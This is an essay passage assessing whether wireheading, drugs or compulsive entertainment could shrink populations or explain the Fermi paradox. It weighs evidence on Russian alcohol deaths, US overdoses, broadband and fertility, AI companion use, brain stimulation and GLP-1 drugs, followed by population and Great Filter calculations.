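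Taken together, the animal experiments count against the idea that a strong enough reward captures everyone who encounters it. They fit a narrower worry about people who are isolated and idle, which is roughly how Turchin and Denkenberger picture the future unemployed. The experiments cannot show how many people live like that, which is a question about society.

### Alcohol and opioids

Russia is the best modern example of a drug harming a whole population. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Khalturina and Korotaev (2008), who blame alcohol for the country's exceptionally high death rate in the late twentieth century. Zaridze and colleagues (2009) compared the drinking habits of people who had died of different causes in three Siberian cities, and estimated that in the 1990s alcohol caused more than half of all deaths between the ages of 15 and 54, when many of those people could still have worked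 or raised children.

But the harm was reversible. The World Health Organization (2019) found that Russian alcohol consumption per person fell by 43% between 2003 and 2016, and credited higher taxes, limits on sales and other controls. Turchin and Denkenberger credit social networks and games instead. Their explanation may hold for some young people, but it leaves out the policies. If the policies caused most of the decline, Russia is evidence that a state can reduce a mass addiction decades after it took hold.

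Birth rates do not follow alcohol consumption very closely. Russian women had about 1.2 children each in 1999, after an economic collapse, and almost 1.8 in 2015. The figure then fell to about 1.4 by 2023, although drinking had not returned to its 1990s level.

The 2018 paper also overstates the risk of moderate drinking. It says that more than 100 grams of alcohol a week takes five years off life expectancy, citing Wood and colleagues (2018). That study found a loss of four to five years only above 350 grams a week, or about 25 American standard drinks. Between 100 and 200 grams, the loss was about six months.

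The paper's American overdose figures contain a larger mistake. It lists 49,000 deaths from opiates in 2017 and 72,000 from "all other drugs", which would total 121,000. The 72,000 figure was the early estimate for all drugs, including opioids. The final count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was about 70,000 deaths, about 48,000 of which involved opioids.

The paper described the growth in deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids as exponential, and for a few years deaths seemed to follow that pattern. The CDC counted about 108,000 overdose deaths in 2022. Deaths then fell slightly in 2023 and by about a quarter in 2024, to about 80,000. Researchers disagree about why. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, became easier to get, more people received treatment, and the fentanyl supply may have weakened. Many of the people at greatest risk may also have already died.

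Even when overdose deaths in the United States peaked, there were about 34 births for each one, so the deaths, though terrible, were far from enough to shrink the population by themselves. Overdose deaths are also a poor measure of how many people are addicted to a drug. Fentanyl made each dose more dangerous, so deaths could rise sharply without a similar rise in users. And a pleasure that stopped people from having children without killing them would not appear in these figures.

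### Screens, companions and births

The fall in birth rates as phones spread doesn't by itself show that screens reduce births. Housing, education, contraception and marriage changed too, and births in Japan and West Germany had already dropped below replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, by the mid-1970s. Better studies compare people who got the technology earlier or later for reasons unrelated to their family plans.

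Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019), in *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?*, used historical accidents in the German telephone network that gave some places fast internet before others. Broadband increased births among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, probably because it let them work from home. Guldi and Herbst (2017) found the opposite effect among American teenagers. The spread of broadband explained at least 7% of the fall in teenage births between 1999 and 2007, though people don't usually count fewer teenage births as civilizational decline. Both studies predate today's video feeds, so they can't rule out that TikTok reduces births, but they count against any simple rule that more screen entertainment means fewer children.

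The evidence on compulsive use is more favourable to the 2018 argument. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American smartphone users, paying some to cut down and giving some a tool to limit their own future use. People who had been paid kept using their phones less after the payments ended, as one would expect with a habit, and many people chose to set limits for themselves. From these responses, the economists estimated that self-control problems, the weakness Yudkowsky and his readers argued about in 2007, cause 31% of social media use. They also found that users somewhat underestimate the problem. The 31% share is large, but by the same estimate more than two-thirds of use has other causes.

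AI companions could be a harder test, because they imitate the company that protected the rats. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, but the participants decided how much to chat. So heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more. Four weeks is also too short to learn anything about marriages or births.

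### New stimulators and a drug against wanting

Methods of stimulating deep brain regions without surgery have improved since 2018. Temporal interference, for example, sends two electric fields through the scalp at slightly different high frequencies. Each field alone has little effect, but where the two overlap, they produce a slower pulse at the difference between the frequencies, which can affect neurons there. Wessel and colleagues (2023) used this method to change activity in the human striatum, a deep region that includes part of the reward system, and their volunteers got better at learning a sequence of finger movements. This makes the precise external targeting discussed in Turchin's paper more realistic, but helping people learn finger movements is very different from producing euphoria.

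Doctors have even targeted the reward system to weaken an addiction. Rezai and colleagues (2025) directed focused ultrasound at the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, in eight people with severe opioid addiction. Their cravings fell sharply, but with so few patients and no comparison group, the trial cannot show how much of the drop the ultrasound caused. Still, a tool that reaches the reward system can reduce wanting as well as increase it, which the 2018 paper's discussion of these devices largely neglects.

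GLP-1 drugs may do something similar by injection. They imitate a gut hormone, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol problems either semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, but they did not drink on fewer days. Klausen and colleagues (2022) tested a related drug, exenatide, in a trial of 127 patients and found that it did not reduce heavy drinking days overall.

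If the effect holds up, these drugs would be a modest version of the brain upgrade that Turchin and Denkenberger proposed as a safeguard. Their proposal requires people to accept the upgrade before they become addicted. GLP-1 drugs would ease that problem because millions of people already take them to lose weight, and any protection against addiction would come as a side effect.

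## Objections: would enough people succumb, and could this explain the Fermi paradox?

No experiment has measured what share of a population would give up work or family for a strong new pleasure. In 2018, two readers of Turchin's post on the EA Forum made different guesses. One agreed that wireheading was a real danger and might even threaten human survival, while the other called the fear of a disaster "pretty absurd".

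### A reader who wanted rules in advance

The worried reader was probably Mike Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), because the comment promotes QRI's work and recommends one of his essays. QRI looks for a precise description of what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant. Johnson expected a device that could produce extreme pleasure or suffering on demand to change the world immediately. He thought people who feel numb or hopeless might care more about preventing a nuclear war once they had felt how good life can be. But he also feared addiction, and thought that some people would turn the research into a weapon.

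He wanted researchers to agree on principles early, and his model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed how to regulate their own work on genetic engineering. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health based binding rules on their guidelines. One of his principles was that nobody should publish usable equations or code for generating suffering. A similar rule for pleasure would stop some recipes before they spread, whereas the legal restrictions that the 2018 paper briefly mentions would work through punishment and stigma. But the first genetic engineers were few, and many depended on public grants. Drug dealers and game companies don't depend on grants, and they can earn more by breaking such a rule.

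Johnson also recommended Gómez-Emilsson's scheme for safe wireheading as perhaps "the best we can hope for". The scheme distinguishes the energetic pleasure of stimulants, the calm pleasure of opioids, and a spiritual kind. Engineers would rewire the brain so that each kind soon faded and made another easier to feel. In Gómez-Emilsson's example, two imaginary users work with zest in the morning, become creative in the afternoon and relax deeply at night. This design would prevent users from stimulating themselves endlessly, but he expects it to take billions of dollars of research. Cruder products will probably reach the market first, and he thinks a generation will probably be "lost" to devices that deliver only one kind of euphoria.

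### A reader who expected most people to refuse

The critic thought the 2018 paper rested on a "vague analogy" with today's primitive drugs, and objected to its claim that a person who feels too good can only stare at things. The critic argued that heroin users get little done because heroin is a depressant and makes them nod off. With finer control over the brain, engineers might give people both great pleasure and a stronger inclination to work. The critic granted that work might bring no further reward to people who already feel too much pleasure, but considered the combination of pleasure and motivation equally plausible.

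Research on wanting and liking supports the critic by showing that drive and pleasure can occur separately. Portenoy and colleagues' patient is a partial counterexample. Her compulsive use of electrical stimulation, which is not a sedative, was eventually accompanied by "virtually complete inactivity", although her pain may have contributed. A stronger drive can also be wasted. Gómez-Emilsson points out that methamphetamine reinforces whatever the user happens to be doing, so people on a binge may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. A useful device would have to direct motivation as well as increase it.

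The critic's better argument is that most people would refuse to wirehead. Most people who could inject heroin don't, mainly because they think it's dangerous, and if wireheading is more harmful, they will fear it more. Putting together a wireheading kit would also take more effort than buying heroin in the nearest city.

Turchin and Denkenberger have a reasonable answer, in their criteria for a super-drug, to the objection that fear and effort would deter most people. Fear protects people only from dangers they can see, and amphetamines, for example, can help users fit in socially at first. By the time the harm is plain, users may have a habit that pushes them towards larger doses. Effort is also a small barrier if the device is a phone, which users don't have to assemble.

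I think fear of harm only protects people against harm to themselves. Someone who spends twenty years on pleasant entertainment and never gets round to having children may stay healthy and content.

A warning label would not deter someone absorbed in a pleasure that does them no harm, although a population in which many people live this way will shrink. The critic's argument therefore applies well to a new drug like heroin but poorly to a pleasure of this kind.

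The critic also expected electrical stimulation to be "crazily safe", because monitoring equipment could cut the current as soon as it detected a problem, and no drug would linger in the body. Stopping the stimulation quickly would help with a seizure or an irregular heartbeat, but less with a compulsion like that of Portenoy's patient. Implants also require surgery. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 3% risk of brain haemorrhage and a 3 to 5% risk of infection for deep brain stimulation done properly, and expect the risks to be higher at illegal clinics.

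Unhappy people may be more likely to succumb. According to Gómez-Emilsson, people with electrodes feel compelled to use them when they are suffering, but can leave them alone when they already feel good. This fits the animal experiments, in which isolated animals did worst.

If women would otherwise have 2.1 children each, wireheading would have to cause a third of them to have none for the average to fall to 1.4, Russia's level in 2023. No illegal hard drug has addicted anywhere near a third of a modern country's population. But the average would fall just as far if every woman had a third fewer children, which is easier to imagine.

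### A factor of ten out of 10²⁰

In a short section on aliens, Turchin and Denkenberger write that wireheading might stop a civilization's development, especially if people also came to believe that no goal is intrinsically better than any other. People who could have endless bliss at home would have little reason to fly to the stars. They then give a reason to doubt this. Some people would be especially reluctant to stimulate themselves, and some minds might come to follow rules ("do what you ought") more than rewards. Natural selection would favour them and, in the long run, overcome any new form of stimulation. They leave open whether humanity would have enough time to adapt.

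Robin Hanson had raised a different doubt in late 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for human enhancement discussed future technology. One member had imagined a machine worn on the head that gave instant, safe pleasure. Another, John Clark, suggested that this could explain the Fermi paradox. Clark also thought that people who could change their goals and personality at will might become someone who did not want to change back, even if their behaviour became suicidal. Hanson found it hard to believe that this could explain "even a factor of 10" out of a Great Filter of about 10²⁰ or more.

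The filter is a product of probabilities. If about 10²⁰ planets could have produced a visible, expanding civilization and none did, the chance for each planet is probably below about 1 in 10²⁰. That chance, *p*, is the chance of passing every step in turn, from the first living cell to the first starship:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Even if wireheading ruined 90% of all technological civilizations, it would contribute only a factor of 10 to the total filter of 10²⁰. Other steps would have to supply the remaining factor of 10¹⁹.

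Hanson could imagine large fractions of a population succumbing to wireheading. He doubted that, on nine planets out of ten, this would destroy the civilization so completely that no equally advanced one appeared there for at least a billion years. A collapse followed by ten thousand years of poverty would be a catastrophe, but it would contribute nothing to the Great Filter if the survivors' descendants recovered and spread to other stars.

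It is hard for one cause to silence every civilization when there are many. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 civilizations reach our level and each independently has a 99% chance of ruining itself through wireheading. On average ten survive, and the chance of no survivors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the failure rate is 99.9%, one survives on average, and the chance of no survivors is still only 37%. A 95% chance of no survivors requires a failure rate of about 99.995%. A single survivor could be enough to fill the galaxy, if Fermi's colleagues were right that this takes only a few million years.

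The result changes if civilizations do not fail independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all technological species share a weakness that lets wireheading ruin them, and a 50% chance that they all lack it and hardly any are ruined. The chance of silence is then about 50%, however many civilizations there are. Miller's argument that animals everywhere follow cues of reproductive success is a reason to expect a shared weakness. But the weakness would also have to affect nearly every member of each species, generation after generation, and natural selection works against that.

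### How a deep decline can end

Consider a second invented case. In a population of 8 billion, 99% succumb to some pleasure and their numbers shrink by 2% a year. The other 1% have a resistance that their children inherit, and their numbers grow by 1% a year. After *t* years, the population as a share of its original size is

P(t) = 0.99 × 0.98ᵗ + 0.01 × 1.01ᵗ

The total falls for 176 years, to about 9% of where it began. The resistant group is by then already the majority, having overtaken the rest after about 152 years, and the population is back to its original size after about 460. Starting with fewer resistant people makes the decline much deeper but does not prevent the recovery:

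| Resistant share at the start | Lowest point | Year of lowest point | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% (about 690 million people) | 176 | about year 460 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% (about 150 million) | 253 | about year 690 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% (about 32 million) | 329 | about year 930 |

Each would be the worst population collapse in recorded history, but none would be a filter, because a thousand years is negligible compared with Hanson's billion. The example also partly answers Turchin and Denkenberger's question about time. Evolution would probably be too slow if it had to produce resistance from scratch, but if some people are already resistant, selection only has to increase their numbers, which takes about five generations in the first case.

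The recovery depends on children staying resistant. A group that grows 1% a year is about 35% larger after 30 years, so it would stop growing if roughly a quarter of each generation left for the majority's way of life. The Amish, a North American religious community that restricts its use of technology, grow faster than this, doubling in number about every 20 years even though roughly 15% of their children leave. Their resistance is largely cultural, so it can spread faster than genetic resistance but can also disappear faster.

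The example also assumes that the pleasure never gets stronger. If temptations improve faster than resistance evolves, as Miller thought, people who can resist today's products might not resist the next ones. But a shrinking society has fewer engineers to invent new temptations and fewer customers to pay for them.

The resistant minority also needs a functioning society. The Amish, for example, buy goods from their neighbours and use modern hospitals. If the resistant 1% depended on the other 99% for medicine, fertilizer and protection, their population could stop growing and start to shrink as the majority disappeared. A world population of 690 million would be about the same as in the early eighteenth century, which is plenty for farming but perhaps too few to maintain a chip industry.

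This suggests a better version of the wireheading filter, one that doesn't require extinction. If the only people who resist are those who reject advanced technology, they could repopulate the planet and never build a starship. From a distance, their world would look dead. But for this to last a billion years, no group could ever learn to use powerful technology without succumbing to wireheading. Such a group would have better tools and medicine than its neighbours, so it would probably outgrow them.

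Selection might also preserve a civilization but little of what people value. Gómez-Emilsson agrees that devices for a single euphoria, without serious engineering to fix their problems, are "an evolutionary dead-end". He is more afraid of what he calls pure replicators, minds that put everything into surviving and reproducing and do not care whether anyone suffers. He argues that happy people could hold out against them by discovering new states of mind and selling the knowledge. That requires buyers, and pure replicators would have no reason to pay for a pleasant experience.

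### Fading out, or never there

A more recent proposal doesn't require a super-drug. *How the pursuit of pleasure could doom all intelligent life* (2023), an article on the website Big Think, blames low birth rates on "emode" technology. The term covers anything from sex toys to TikTok that provides emotional rewards apart from having children. The article argues that people use this technology to manage their feelings and have fewer children as a result, without intending to shrink the population. It applies the same argument to aliens in three stages. First, natural selection slowly produces a species clever enough to develop technology. The species then uses that technology to improve its life and loses some of its drive to reproduce. Finally, it dies out, typically through a "blissful fade-out".

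The Emode hypothesis avoids the critic's point about heroin, because people don't fear ordinary pleasures. Natural selection is a harder objection, because it continues after a species invents contraception. Once sex no longer leads reliably to children, evolution favours people who want children for their own sake, or who belong to communities that expect them. For the hypothesis to explain the Fermi paradox, this process would have to fail on nearly every planet. The article also predicts that the world's population will peak in about 40 years, whereas the United Nations in 2024 expected a peak in the 2080s, and a peak at either time would be far from extinction.

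The hypothesis also assumes that only a mind with feelings can have goals of its own and invent technology. Without that assumption, a species could die out happily while its machines colonized the galaxy. The article concludes that AI without feelings must remain a tool. AI agents now carry out long software projects and find new mathematical proofs, so either the assumption is wrong or those agents have feelings.

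The article adds that intelligent species may be so rare and short-lived that two of them seldom exist near each other at the same time. But if they are rare enough, we would not detect any others even if they never declined. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord (2018) developed this possibility in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They examined the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins and the time a civilization remains detectable. For each factor, they used the whole range of values that current knowledge allows rather than the usual single best guess.

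"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simple example to show the difference between using point estimates and accounting for uncertainty. Suppose a civilization arises at a star only if nine conditions are met, each with a probability of 0.1. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is negligible. Now suppose we know only that each probability lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%. A few low values can make the product tiny, while high values produce crowded galaxies that keep the average at 100.

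The real uncertainties are far larger, especially about how often life begins. Given that we see no aliens, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for our galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The ranges are wide because they come from different methods and assumptions, and a critic could reasonably dispute how much weight the paper gives to extremely low chances of life beginning. If life rarely begins, that would be a Great Filter in Hanson's terms, but one we had already passed. Our failure to see aliens would then not be evidence that wireheading, or anything else, destroys civilizations like ours.
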